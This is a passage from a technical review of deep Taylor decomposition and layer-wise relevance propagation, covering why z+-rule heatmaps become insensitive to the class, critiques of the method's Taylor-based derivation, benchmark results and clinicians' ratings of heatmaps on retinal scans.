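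### Averages of averages

The cause is the z+-rule. For each layer, the fractions by which the rule divides relevance form a matrix Z, with a column for each neuron in the upper layer. Multiplying the upper layer's relevances by Z gives the lower layer's. No entry of Z is negative, and each column adds up to 1, ignoring any relevance that goes to a bias. A backward pass through n layers multiplies the starting relevances by n such matrices.

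Each neuron has its own heatmap, the one that would result if that neuron had a relevance of 1 and all others had none. A neuron one layer higher divides its relevance among several such neurons, so its heatmap is a weighted average of theirs. The heatmaps of neurons two layers higher are averages of those averages. Heatmaps resemble each other more with each layer, so those of the output neurons, which represent the different classes, are the most alike.

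Suppose that each layer has two neurons and that every layer has the matrix

Z = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and class B with all of it on the second, (0, 1). The first step for class A gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. The next steps continue in the same way:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
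| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

The classes start with opposite explanations, but each layer shrinks the difference between them to a fifth of its previous size. After three layers, their maps are too similar to tell apart by eye. After ten, the difference would be about 0.0000001, close to the rounding error of the arithmetic that neural networks normally use.

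The product of the three matrices is [[0.504, 0.496], [0.496, 0.504]], whose two columns are almost equal. A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into the same pattern, and only its size can vary. For a heatmap, the size is the total relevance, which equals the score. Software usually rescales heatmaps for display, which removes that difference too.

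The maps in this example become uniform, but maps that barely depend on the class can also look sharp. One more layer at the bottom could send 90% of the first neuron's relevance to pixel 1 and 70% of the second's. Pixel 1 would then receive 80.08% of the relevance for class A and 79.92% for class B. Both maps would show a bright pixel 1 and look like a convincing explanation, but the image and the lower layers determine which pixels are bright.

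Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is non-zero in both, which here means that two neurons draw on entirely separate inputs. Such neurons are not averaged together, so their heatmaps can stay different.

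Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of this convergence matters. In a simulation with positive random matrices of roughly the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Dense layers mix all their inputs and satisfy the theorem's conditions. Convolution layers mix only neighbouring positions, so the relevances converge quickly at each position but more slowly across the image. In ResNet-50, however, the last feature maps have only 7 × 7 positions, so a few successive 3 × 3 convolutions mix most of the image.

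The w²-rule and the zB-rule, which are used in the first layer, don't make the heatmap depend more on the class, because their fractions are also non-negative. A heatmap that depends mainly on the lower layers tends to follow edges and outlines. Sixt and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding by Geirhos and colleagues that image classifiers often rely more on texture than on shape. A classifier may label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, but a heatmap of the outline wouldn't show that the skin's texture was the reason.

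### What negative relevance changes

A weighted average is guaranteed to lie between its inputs only if the weights are non-negative. If the matrix were [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] instead, its columns would still add up to 1, so it would conserve relevance. After three layers, class A would have relevance scores of (4.5, −3.5) and class B would have (−3.5, 4.5).

The classes now stay distinct, but the shares have grown to several times the score they are supposed to divide, and they would keep growing with every layer. Earlier sections criticised the z-rule for this noise. Here, both the noise and the sensitivity to the class come from negative entries, which preserve small differences between neurons, including differences unrelated to the class.

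A little negative relevance isn't enough to prevent convergence. In tests by Sixt and colleagues, the LRP rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier heatmaps, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

DeepLIFT avoids this by explaining the difference between an image's score and that of a reference image, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other. For example, negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When the researchers removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. Positive and negative relevance then each had their own chain of matrices, and the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries.

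### Different rules for the dense layers

LRP's developers already knew about the problem in 2017, when Montavon and colleagues recommended in a tutorial using few dense layers so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept as it moved back through the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) examined a remedy that researchers had gradually adopted and that doesn't change the network. It uses the z-rule or the ε-rule in the dense layers, where mixing is strongest, and a rule such as the z+-rule in the convolution layers. In the first layer, it uses the zB-rule or a rule that spreads relevance evenly.

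For a picture with a cat and a dog, applying one rule throughout VGG-16 produced heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" that marked much the same areas. With the combined rules, each heatmap concentrated on the right animal.

They also measured how much positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007. They first checked that the networks mainly use the objects, and found that covering the object lowered the score more than covering its surroundings. They conclude that the combined rules locate objects and separate classes better. The conclusion about separating classes depends mostly on Pascal VOC, where a picture can contain several labelled classes. ImageNet labels only one class per picture, so a method could do well there by always marking the most conspicuous object.

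Sixt and colleagues agree that the maps for VGG-16 now change, but argue that they change only coarsely. The convergence still happens, but it starts later, when the backward pass reaches the convolution layers. Sixt and Landgraf describe the result as a fixed map whose brightness the dense layers can adjust region by region. If the last feature maps have 8 × 8 positions, there are 64 such regions.

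Suppose the convolution layers always give 70% of a cat region's relevance to the outline and 30% to the fur. The dense layers assign this region 90% of the relevance for "tiger cat" and 20% for "Bernese mountain dog". The outline then gets 63% in the first map and 14% in the second, and the fur gets 27% and 6%. The cat is much brighter in the first map, but the ratio of outline to fur is 7 to 3 in both.

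The combined rules can therefore show which of two animals a score refers to, although they failed to do so on ResNet-50. They are less suited to showing why the network chose "tiger cat" over "Persian cat", since both scores come from the same part of the picture and the classes differ in their details. The combined rules also no longer guarantee that relevance is positive.

### Subtracting the other classes

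Another remedy is to subtract a second heatmap computed for the competing classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed such a method in 2018. It divides each map by its sum, subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class, and keeps only the positive values. A related version of excitation backprop also computes relevances with the signs of the last layer's weights reversed. It subtracts these from the original relevances in that layer, then propagates the difference down through the network.

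Subtracting another class's map makes the maps more sensitive to the class. In the two-neuron example, subtracting class B's map from class A's leaves (0.008, −0.008) after three layers. This result shows a clear difference in the right direction when rescaled for display.

But the remedy can only magnify the difference that survived the averaging. Sixt and colleagues point out that the maps would become class-insensitive again with more dense layers. A rescaled difference looks equally bold whether it was half of the original relevance or a millionth of it, so anyone who uses such a map needs to know how large the difference was before rescaling.

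### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) questions whether heatmaps for different classes should differ much. An image classifier detects all the important features in a picture regardless of the class being explained, and only the last layer combines them into separate class scores. Similar heatmaps are therefore unsurprising, at least for networks trained to name one object per picture.

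This is a fair point about the lower layers, but a heatmap should still depend on the last layer. That layer determines which of the detected features count for "cat", and a map that stays the same when the layer's weights are random contains no information about the decision.

Arras and colleagues therefore chose a task in which the relevant object varies. Their benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and picks one of 28 answers. Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns one object, so the researchers know where most of the relevance should fall. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations.

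The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The researchers tried several variants of each explanation method and kept the one that scored best. For LRP, the winner was the z+-rule in the hidden layers with the zB-rule in the first layer, which is the deep Taylor configuration. The table shows averages for the simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | Relevance on the target object | Top-ranked pixels on the target object |
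|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor rules | 85% | 72% |
| z+-rule in every layer | 80% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 53% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 43% | 31% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 17% |

For the second column, the researchers took the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the object covers, and counted how many lay on the object. Deep Taylor decomposition came first on both measures. On complex questions that didn't involve counting, it still placed 82% of its relevance on the objects the question referred to. When the network was almost certain of its answer to a simple question, the figure in the first column rose to 90%.

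These results seem incompatible with the claim that the heatmaps ignore the upper layers. Arras and colleagues' network had 12 layers, so they suggested that the convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers. The six-layer network in the earlier tests is evidence against this, although it was a plain classifier.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment to find the explanation. They trained a network of the same type, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps under three conditions: the correct answer, a wrong answer of the same kind, and the correct answer to a different question about the same scene. The relevance moved to other objects when the question changed, but the map did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one.

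The network's design explains both results. Its convolution layers turn the scene into an 8 × 8 grid, and the next part of the network processes all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of positions, with a numerical summary of the question attached to each pair. The question therefore affects the activations below the final layers, and the z+-rule multiplies by these activations. Objects that match the question produce stronger activations and so receive more relevance. The network determines the answer in later layers, where the z+-rule loses the information about which answer is being explained.

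If the question is about the material of the cyan sphere, the evidence for "metal" and for "rubber" should both be on that sphere, so a heatmap that stays the same for both answers can still be in the right place. The benchmark is good evidence that deep Taylor decomposition can find the object a question refers to in such a network. But the benchmark can't detect class insensitivity, because it changes the question and never the answer being explained.

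### The dispute over randomisation tests

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises objections to the test with random weights. Its co-authors include Montavon, Samek and Müller, who helped develop deep Taylor decomposition.

They start from two kinds of test that give conflicting results about which methods are best. In one, they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest on 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. In the other test, which used random weights, the order was roughly the opposite.

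One reason is that noise does well when the aim is a low similarity. The SSIM of two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why gradient-based methods pass so easily.

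Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant, so it should stay dark in both maps. Skip connections also carry information past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so a faithful heatmap should hardly change.

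Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs through random weights with a mean of zero, and one group is five times as active as the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has only about a 6% chance of contributing more. The parts of the image that excite the lower layers most will therefore often remain prominent, even though the new weights are meaningless.

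Other researchers had objected to details of the original tests. For example, integrated gradients failed when the comparison ignored the sign of the relevance but passed when it included the sign. Results also varied with the task and the network.

Together, these are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But Binder and colleagues accept the test's premise that changing the weights should change the explanation, and they would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether it does.

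Their objections are a weaker defense of the z+-rule. Noise explains why some methods pass, but not why the deep Taylor maps for two different classes are nearly identical. That comparison involves no random weights, so skip connections and surviving activations can't explain the result either. The third test didn't change the weights or rely on SSIM. Strong activations may have contributed to the agreement in that test, but the z-rule multiplies by the same activations and its results still differed. There is also a mathematical reason, independent of the experiments, to expect the convergence. The blurring test measures whether a map finds pixels that matter to the network, which a map can do without distinguishing between classes.

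### When insensitivity matters

A heatmap's insensitivity to the class does little harm when the picture contains only one kind of object and the heatmap only has to show where it is, because the features that excite the lower layers are then mostly those of the object. Sixt and colleagues add that it also does little harm when small local signs are enough for the prediction, as with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The problem went unnoticed for so long partly because ordinary test collections such as MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet mostly have one labelled object per picture. It was also easy to blame the network when a heatmap looked odd.

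The heatmap becomes misleading when a picture contains several classes. A user who asks for the evidence for "dog" may get a map that also marks the cat, and may conclude that the network confuses the two animals. Similarly, if an X-ray shows two abnormalities, each with its own score, the map for one could highlight both, and the doctor couldn't tell from the map that this had happened.

A heatmap that doesn't depend on the class can hide errors in the upper layers. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered a network to answer "sphere" whenever it saw a cube, the map would stay the same. It would also stay the same if developers retrained only the final layers for a new task. This limits the method's usefulness after transfer learning. If a team keeps an ImageNet network's convolution layers fixed and trains new dense layers on scans, the deep Taylor map will mostly show what the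 old layers respond to. It may mark a tumour because the tumour has sharp edges, even if the new layers have learned nothing about tumours.

Users can check whether the heatmap depends on the class by computing it for a second class, which takes only one more backward pass. If the two maps look the same, users can't tell from them why the network preferred one class to the other.

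## Whether Taylor's theorem justifies the rules

The z+-rule causes the class insensitivity, yet researchers have treated its mathematical derivation as a reason to trust the heatmaps. In 2022, for example, Holzinger and colleagues praised LRP for its "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf quote this passage in their study of the derivation, published the same year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They asked whether a flaw in the theory could explain why the heatmaps ignore the upper layers.

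The derivation has four premises:

1. Each neuron's relevance is a function of the activations in the layer below.
2. This function has a root point near the actual activations at which Taylor's theorem applies.
3. The first-order expansion at that point is exact, so no relevance is lost in the remainder.
4. The expansions of successive layers combine into an explanation of the whole network.

All four hold for a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its neurons, if we adopt the convention of using the active side's slope at the kink. Problems arise when the network has a second hidden layer.

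### Relevance as a function of the layer below

The first premise is true, because the activations of one layer determine everything above it, including the relevances propagated back down. But the training-free relevance model replaces the true function with the neuron's activation times a constant. Sixt and Landgraf accept such a constant only within one linear region, because another input may lead to a completely different output.

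With the z+-rule, the factor can vary even there. The two-layer example in the section on deep networks had hidden neurons A, B and C with activations of 3, 1 and 3, and weights to the output of 2, 3 and −1. The rule gave A a relevance of 4. If A changes while B and C stay the same, the score is 2A and the relevance of A is

R_A = [2A / (2A + 3)] · 2A = 4A² / (2A + 3)

The relevance model uses 4/3 times A instead:

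| Activation of A | Relevance under the z+-rule | Relevance according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true relevance follows a curve because the rule divides by a sum that includes A, not because any neuron switches on or off between these rows. At A = 0 the curve is flat, so a first-order expansion of the true relevance there would pass nothing to the pixels. The method passes on the full 4 because it takes its slope from the model's straight line. In a wide layer, where A would be one of many terms in the sum, the curve would usually be straighter.

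### Where a valid root can lie

A first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only within one linear region, so a point where the output is zero is not necessarily a valid root.

Sixt and Landgraf show this with a layer whose biases are all −1. At the origin its output is zero, but so is its gradient. With one input and a weight of 1, such a neuron computes max(0, x − 1), and for an input of 3 its output is 2:

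| Expansion point | Slope | Relevance of the input | Output to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, the true slope there | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1, taken from the active side | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, taken from the active side | 2 | 2 |

Montavon and colleagues required biases of zero or less partly so that the origin would be a root. The counterexample refutes that reason but does little to undermine the rules for a single neuron. Those rules need only a point where the neuron is about to switch off, and the line from the input towards the origin passes through such a point at x = 1.

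Expanding one neuron at a time might seem to avoid the tiny linear regions of a deep network. Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition is that it does not. Let N_f(a) be the linear region of the score around a layer's activations a, and N_R(a) the corresponding region for the relevances. Then

N_R(a) ⊆ N_f(a)

so the recursion can't enlarge the area in which a root may lie. The relevance that reaches a neuron has passed through all the layers above, and any kink in those layers can also be a kink in the relevance.

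Suppose a neuron h passes a non-negative input x on unchanged, and the output above it is max(0, h − 2). For an input of 5, the score and the relevance of h are both 3. The z+-rule places the root at x = 0, where h is zero. But the relevance of h is zero for every x from 0 to 2, so the rule's root is in a different linear region from the input.

The proposition is stricter than necessary in one respect. It treats the relevances of a layer together, whereas the method gives each neuron its own root. Consider

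f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

At x = 3 the score is 5, and the two neurons have their roots at 0 and 1. The second neuron is off at 0, so the first neuron's root is outside the network's linear region around 3. Yet the two expansions correctly give 3 and 2. Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept any point on a neuron's active side as valid in a network with one hidden layer. A root outside the network's linear region is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the neuron's expansion is wrong.

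### Locating the roots in a small network

Nothing in the rules keeps their roots in the right region. To check where the roots fall, Sixt and Landgraf built an untrained network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons, using random weights and biases of zero or less. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1, computed the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Points in the same region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the test could overestimate the number of roots in the same region as their input but not underestimate it.

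With the γ-rule at γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, when all of them should have. In 13.85% of cases, moving to the root didn't change the network's output, so the root can't explain that output. The z-rule, the w²-rule and the z+-rule also placed some of their roots in the wrong region.

Sixt and Landgraf wanted to disprove the general claim that the rules guarantee valid roots. An untrained toy network is enough for that, because the guarantee would have to hold for random weights too. But 38.70% is not an estimate for VGG-16. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they can have far more linear regions, but training also moves the boundaries between regions.

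The exact figures are also not fully reliable. The test compares the whole network's gradients, so it can reject roots that are valid for their own neuron, like the one at 0 in the example above. The paper's pseudocode moves from the input until the neuron's weighted sum has fallen by the neuron's relevance. To reach the root, the sum should fall by the neuron's activation (before the ReLU, which makes no difference for an active neuron). Neuron A, with an activation of 3 and a relevance of 4, would end up at −1 instead of 0. If a neuron has no relevance, the step has length zero, so the supposed root is the input itself and the output doesn't change.

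Each rule divides relevance by the same formula whether or not its root is valid, so the heatmaps are the same either way. The experiment tests the justification for the rules, not the quality of the explanations.

### Roots that stay put and roots that move

Suppose every root were in the right region. The explanation would still depend on how the roots respond to small changes in the input. For a single activation a with root ã, the relevance is

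R = s · (a − ã)

where s is the slope of the function above. To expand this relevance in turn, the next layer down needs its slope:

dR/da = s · (1 − dã/da)

If the root stays where it is when the activation changes slightly, dã/da is zero and the slope is just s. Each layer then passes down its ordinary slope, the chain rule multiplies these slopes together, and the result for the whole network is

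R(x) = ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

plus any relevance left over at the root x̃. The roots in the hidden layers have dropped out entirely. If x̃ is the origin and no relevance remains there, this is gradient × input. Sixt and Landgraf thereby generalise the known result for the z-rule to all roots that are locally constant.

Using the same root for every image in a linear region brings back the noisy gradient that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to avoid, although it would be a sensible choice in that one search could find the root for the whole region. The z+-rule avoids this problem because it leaves inputs with negative weights at their current values, so its root changes whenever those inputs do.

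Moving roots have the opposite problem. If dã/da is 0.9, the neuron passes down a tenth of the ordinary slope, and if it is −1, the neuron passes down twice the ordinary slope. Two ways of choosing roots can give the same root for an image but differ in how that root moves as a changes. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice could produce almost any explanation, and that a theory that can justify anything is "clearly insufficient".

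The neuron used earlier to compare the rules, with inputs (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and a score of 1, is enough to see how much freedom there is. Expanding it at a root (r, r) gives relevances of

(2 − r, r − 1)

For any r from 1 to 2, these add up to 1, neither is negative, the root is a possible pair of ReLU activations, and the expansion has no remainder. At r = 1 the first input gets all the relevance, and at r = 2 the second does. Values in between give every other split, so Montavon and colleagues' formal requirements, even taken together, allow any split of this neuron's relevance between its two inputs.

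Some neurons allow only one set of shares. If both weights were 1, the only root with non-negative inputs would be the origin, and the shares would have to be 2 and 1. "Any explanation" is therefore an exaggeration if the point must be a true root within the permitted range, but Sixt and Landgraf require only that it lie in the right linear region.

They contrast this freedom with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each adds to the possible teams. Exactly one division satisfies the method's four axioms, but deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable axioms that single out one rule.

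Smooth activation functions don't solve the problem either. With softplus there are no kinks, so the root could be anywhere. But the first-order expansion is then no longer exact, and s itself changes with the activation, which adds another term to the slope:

dR/da = s · (1 − dã/da) + (ds/da) · (a − ã)

The term ds/da is a second derivative of the function above. Each further layer requires another differentiation, which raises the order of the derivatives. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. In a ReLU network, ds/da is zero because s is constant within each linear region.

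### The rules as approximations

Sixt and Landgraf hold the method to a stricter standard than its developers did. The developers offered the relevance model only as an approximation, which can be useful even if its assumptions are not quite true. But users need some idea of how large the error is, and Sixt and Landgraf point out that nothing bounds it when a root lies outside the linear region.

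Conservation and positivity follow from the form of the z+-rule, whether or not the roots are valid. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare conservation to an electrical circuit, where the current that flows into each junction also flows out. Both properties would hold even if someone had guessed the rules, so they can't show that the derivation is sound.

A better defence is that researchers now choose rules by how they behave. In a 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon and co-authors recommended different rules for different layers. Sixt and Landgraf object that the overview gave vague reasons, such as avoiding "spurious variations", and advised asking the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, gives the more practical reason that combined rules have proved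 more faithful to the model than any single rule.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) is a recent example of choosing a rule this way. The researchers first tested LRP on artificial graphs in which they knew which nodes carried the signal. When the signal had a clear structure, such as a hub or a pathway, the model classified the examples perfectly, so errors in the explanations were unlikely to come from wrong predictions.

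| Rules | Top-ranked node carries the signal | Relevance on the true nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule and γ-rule | 100% | about 93–98% |
| z+-rule and αβ-rule | about 60–64% | about 55–67% |

All the rules performed poorly when the signal was sparse, and the researchers used the ε-rule for the rest of their study. On the CLEVR-XAI scenes, the z+-rule with the zB-rule in the first layer had outperformed the other LRP variants. The best rule evidently depends on the network and the task. The Taylor derivation gives no way to predict which rule that will be, so it is more useful for finding candidate rules than for justifying trust in any of them.

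Sixt (2024) repeated the criticism in a doctoral dissertation, describing the method as either under-constrained or reducible to gradient × input. The previous section's objections to randomisation tests don't answer this criticism, because it concerns the derivation and would hold even if every heatmap had passed those tests.

### Attempts at firmer ground

Kindermans and colleagues had tried to settle the choice of root with data in 2017, five years before Sixt and Landgraf's analysis. Their method, PatternAttribution, is the version of deep Taylor decomposition that learns the signal's direction. In its simplest form, it measures how each input x_i varies together with the neuron's weighted sum y across many images, and moves towards the root in the direction

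v_i = cov(x_i, y) / Σ_i' w_i' cov(x_i', y)

where cov is the covariance. In the earlier distractor example, with weights of 1 and −1, the neuron's output equals the signal. If the signal is unrelated to the distractor, the input without the signal has no covariance with the output. The formula therefore gives the correct direction in both versions of the example, (1, 0) when the signal is in the first input and (0, −1) when it lowers the second.

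PatternAttribution therefore supplies the criterion that the theory lacks, but it assumes that the signal can be estimated from such covariances. It does not ensure that the root stays in the right linear region, and its heatmaps also failed the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory and recommended methods with a simpler rationale. One is to delete information from the input and measure how much can be removed before the output changes. Another is to test whether a concept can be predicted from the network's intermediate activations. They also suggested using a simpler model whenever it performs about as well.

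A more recent approach rewrites the network before explaining it. *Hidden Monotonicity* splits a trained ReLU network into two convex functions, g and h, whose difference is the original score:

f(x) = g(x) − h(x)

The split starts from the identity max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Each activation x becomes a pair with x = x⁺ − x⁻. If P contains a layer's positive weights and M the sizes of its negative ones, the layer computes

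z⁺ = P x⁺ + M x⁻

z⁻ = M x⁺ + P x⁻

and passes on the pair max(z⁺, z⁻) and z⁻. The difference between the two is exactly what the original ReLU neuron would have passed on.

The split bears on the Taylor argument in two ways, although *Hidden Monotonicity* cites deep Taylor decomposition only as related work and doesn't try to repair its derivation. First, all the weights in the split network are non-negative, so for non-negative activations without biases, the z-rule, the γ-rule and the z+-rule give the same result and there is no need to choose between them. Second, each stream is convex, and a convex function never falls below its first-order expansion, so the sign of the remainder is known, though its size is not.

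But the split introduces its own arbitrary choice, because the same number can be written as a difference in many ways. For the score x1 + x2 at (1, 1), writing both inputs as 1 − 0 gives each a relevance of 1 in the positive stream. Writing the first as 5 − 4 instead changes the relevances to 5 and 1, although the score is still 2.

The practical results are mixed as well. *Hidden Monotonicity* tested SplitLRP, its version of LRP for the split network, on 566 photographs. One measure was how often the most relevant pixel lay on the object. Another was how quickly the score fell as the researchers replaced the top-ranked 5% of pixels with the image's average colour. On this second measure, a higher number means a faster fall. For the γ-rule on VGG-16, the table uses the configuration that located objects best.

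| Measure | Network | SplitLRP | γ-rule | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixel on the object | VGG-16 | 87% | 68% | 46% |
| Most relevant pixel on the object | ResNet-18 | 59% | 85% | 44% |
| Fall in score | VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.203 |
| Fall in score | ResNet-18 | 0.056 | 0.213 | 0.147 |

SplitLRP located objects better than the γ-rule on VGG-16 but much worse on ResNet-18. On both networks, removing pixels in the order SplitLRP ranked them lowered the score more slowly than removing them in random order.

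## Use on medical images and ratings by clinicians

Taylor's theorem doesn't single out one set of rules, so the case for deep Taylor decomposition depends largely on how useful its heatmaps are. Some of the most favourable evidence comes from medicine. In a 2020 comparison of methods on retinal scans, clinicians preferred its heatmaps to those of every other method they saw.

### Fourteen clinicians and sixty retinal scans

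In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) trained a standard convolutional network, Inception-v3, on 84,000 optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to show the retina in cross-section. The network had to distinguish healthy eyes from three conditions: choroidal neovascularization (abnormal new blood vessels), diabetic macular edema (swelling from leaked fluid) and drusen (small deposits under the retina). It classified 993 of 1,000 test scans correctly.

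The researchers then used 13 attribution methods to explain 60 scans, 20 for each disease. Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists, with a median of five years' experience in retinal diagnosis, rated the heatmaps from 0 (no relevance) to 5 (fully relevant). Some people give higher ratings than others, so the researchers subtracted each clinician's average from that clinician's ratings and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 5.

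The table shows median ratings for some of the methods. SHAP estimates Shapley values. The researchers ran two variants of it, and the table includes the higher-rated one.

| Method | All scans | Neovascularization | Edema | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor | 3.85 | 3.80 | 3.48 | 3.99 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.29 | 3.23 | 3.26 | 3.71 |
| SHAP | 3.26 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 3.53 |
| Saliency | 2.61 | 2.47 | 2.72 | 2.61 |
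| Integrated gradients | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.57 |
| LRP, z-rule | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| Occlusion | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The clinicians rated deep Taylor decomposition highest for all three diseases, explaining that it covered more of the diseased area. They also remarked that it and every other method except SHAP mainly marked boundaries. SHAP also marked some of the inside of a swelling, but its partial coverage lowered its rating.

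Part of deep Taylor's lead may come from how the maps were displayed. The researchers left negative relevance visible in blue, and some clinicians found it distracting, especially in the LRP maps. Hiding the blue pixels might have narrowed the gap but probably wouldn't have closed it, because the saliency maps also showed only positive evidence and their median rating was just 2.61.

The clinicians agreed with one another only moderately. For most pairs, the rank correlation between their ratings was around 0.5, where 1 means they ranked the heatmaps identically. The highest was 0.76. Two pairs had slightly negative correlations, and both included the same optometrist, who had relatively little experience with these scans. Eleven of the 14 clinicians said they would like an explainable system to help them in practice.

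### Plausibility and fidelity

An ophthalmologist can see where the disease is in a scan, but not which pixels the network used. The ratings therefore measure plausibility (how well a heatmap agrees with an expert's view of the disease) rather than fidelity (how well it shows what the network based its prediction on).

Suppose a network detects edema from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of each image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, and a clinician would probably rate it 0. A heatmap that outlined the edema might get a 5, even though it would not reveal this serious fault in the network.

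The image regions a network uses and those a clinician considers relevant often coincide when the network has learned to recognise the disease itself. But heatmaps are most useful when it hasn't, or when it misdiagnoses a patient. The retinal network made only seven mistakes on 1,000 test scans, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether a deep Taylor heatmap would alert a doctor to an error.

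In their review of medical imaging from the same year, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that expert ratings can favour methods that match the observer's expectations over methods that explain the model. They still consider agreement with an expert the more relevant measure in practice, partly because it helps developers build systems that users will trust. Building trust is a reasonable goal if the heatmaps are also faithful to the model, but a plausible heatmap that isn't faithful could make a doctor trust a prediction they should doubt.

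The ranking gives some reason for concern. Occlusion came last, although it was the method that directly measured changes in the output. Its patches were 64 pixels wide, which made its heatmaps coarse and may have hurt its rating. The two top-rated methods, deep Taylor decomposition and guided backpropagation, do badly on randomisation tests.

Singh and colleagues mention this kind of problem for guided backpropagation, which they say acts as an edge detector and doesn't reveal how the model decides. They don't discuss whether the same might be true of the method that won their comparison. Edges are a good guide to disease in these scans, since pockets of fluid and deposits tend to have visible borders. A heatmap that followed edges could therefore look clinically sensible while containing little information about the network's upper layers. That would also fit the clinicians' remark about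 boundaries.

One could test this by mixing in heatmaps from a copy of the network with random weights in its upper layers, which the retinal study did not do. If clinicians rated these as highly as heatmaps from the trained network, their ratings couldn't be evidence that the heatmaps reflect what those layers had learned.

### Adding an estimate of uncertainty

The high rating led to further use of the method. In *Uncertainty aware and explainable diagnosis of retinal disease*, Singh, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) combined its heatmaps with an estimate of the uncertainty in the network's predictions. They called the method "proven" based on an earlier comparison.

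Their network had six convolution layers and classified each scan as showing a normal retina or one of four diseases. They trained it on a large collection of scans, then on 459 scans from a smaller one, and tested it on another 113. To estimate uncertainty, they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Dropout is normally used only during training, but they kept it on during testing and ran each scan through the network 1,000 times. If the outputs for a scan vary a lot between runs, the prediction has high uncertainty. Scans that fell below a confidence threshold for their class went to a human expert.

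Accuracy rose from 88.5% on all the test scans to 93.7% on those that remained. The paper's text gives the number of scans set aside as 27, but the table lists 95 remaining scans, which would mean 18 were set aside. The accuracy fits the table, since 89 correct answers out of 95 is 93.7%. If 18 is correct, the referred scans included seven of the network's 13 errors and 11 scans that it had classified correctly.

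The uncertainty estimate alone determined which scans to refer, so the heatmaps did not contribute to this improvement. The researchers observed that heatmaps looked more clinically relevant when the network was more certain, but they based this on looking at examples. The network also seemed to them most sensitive to areas of high contrast, such as the boundary between the retina and the gel in front of it. This could be a property of the network, the heatmaps or both.

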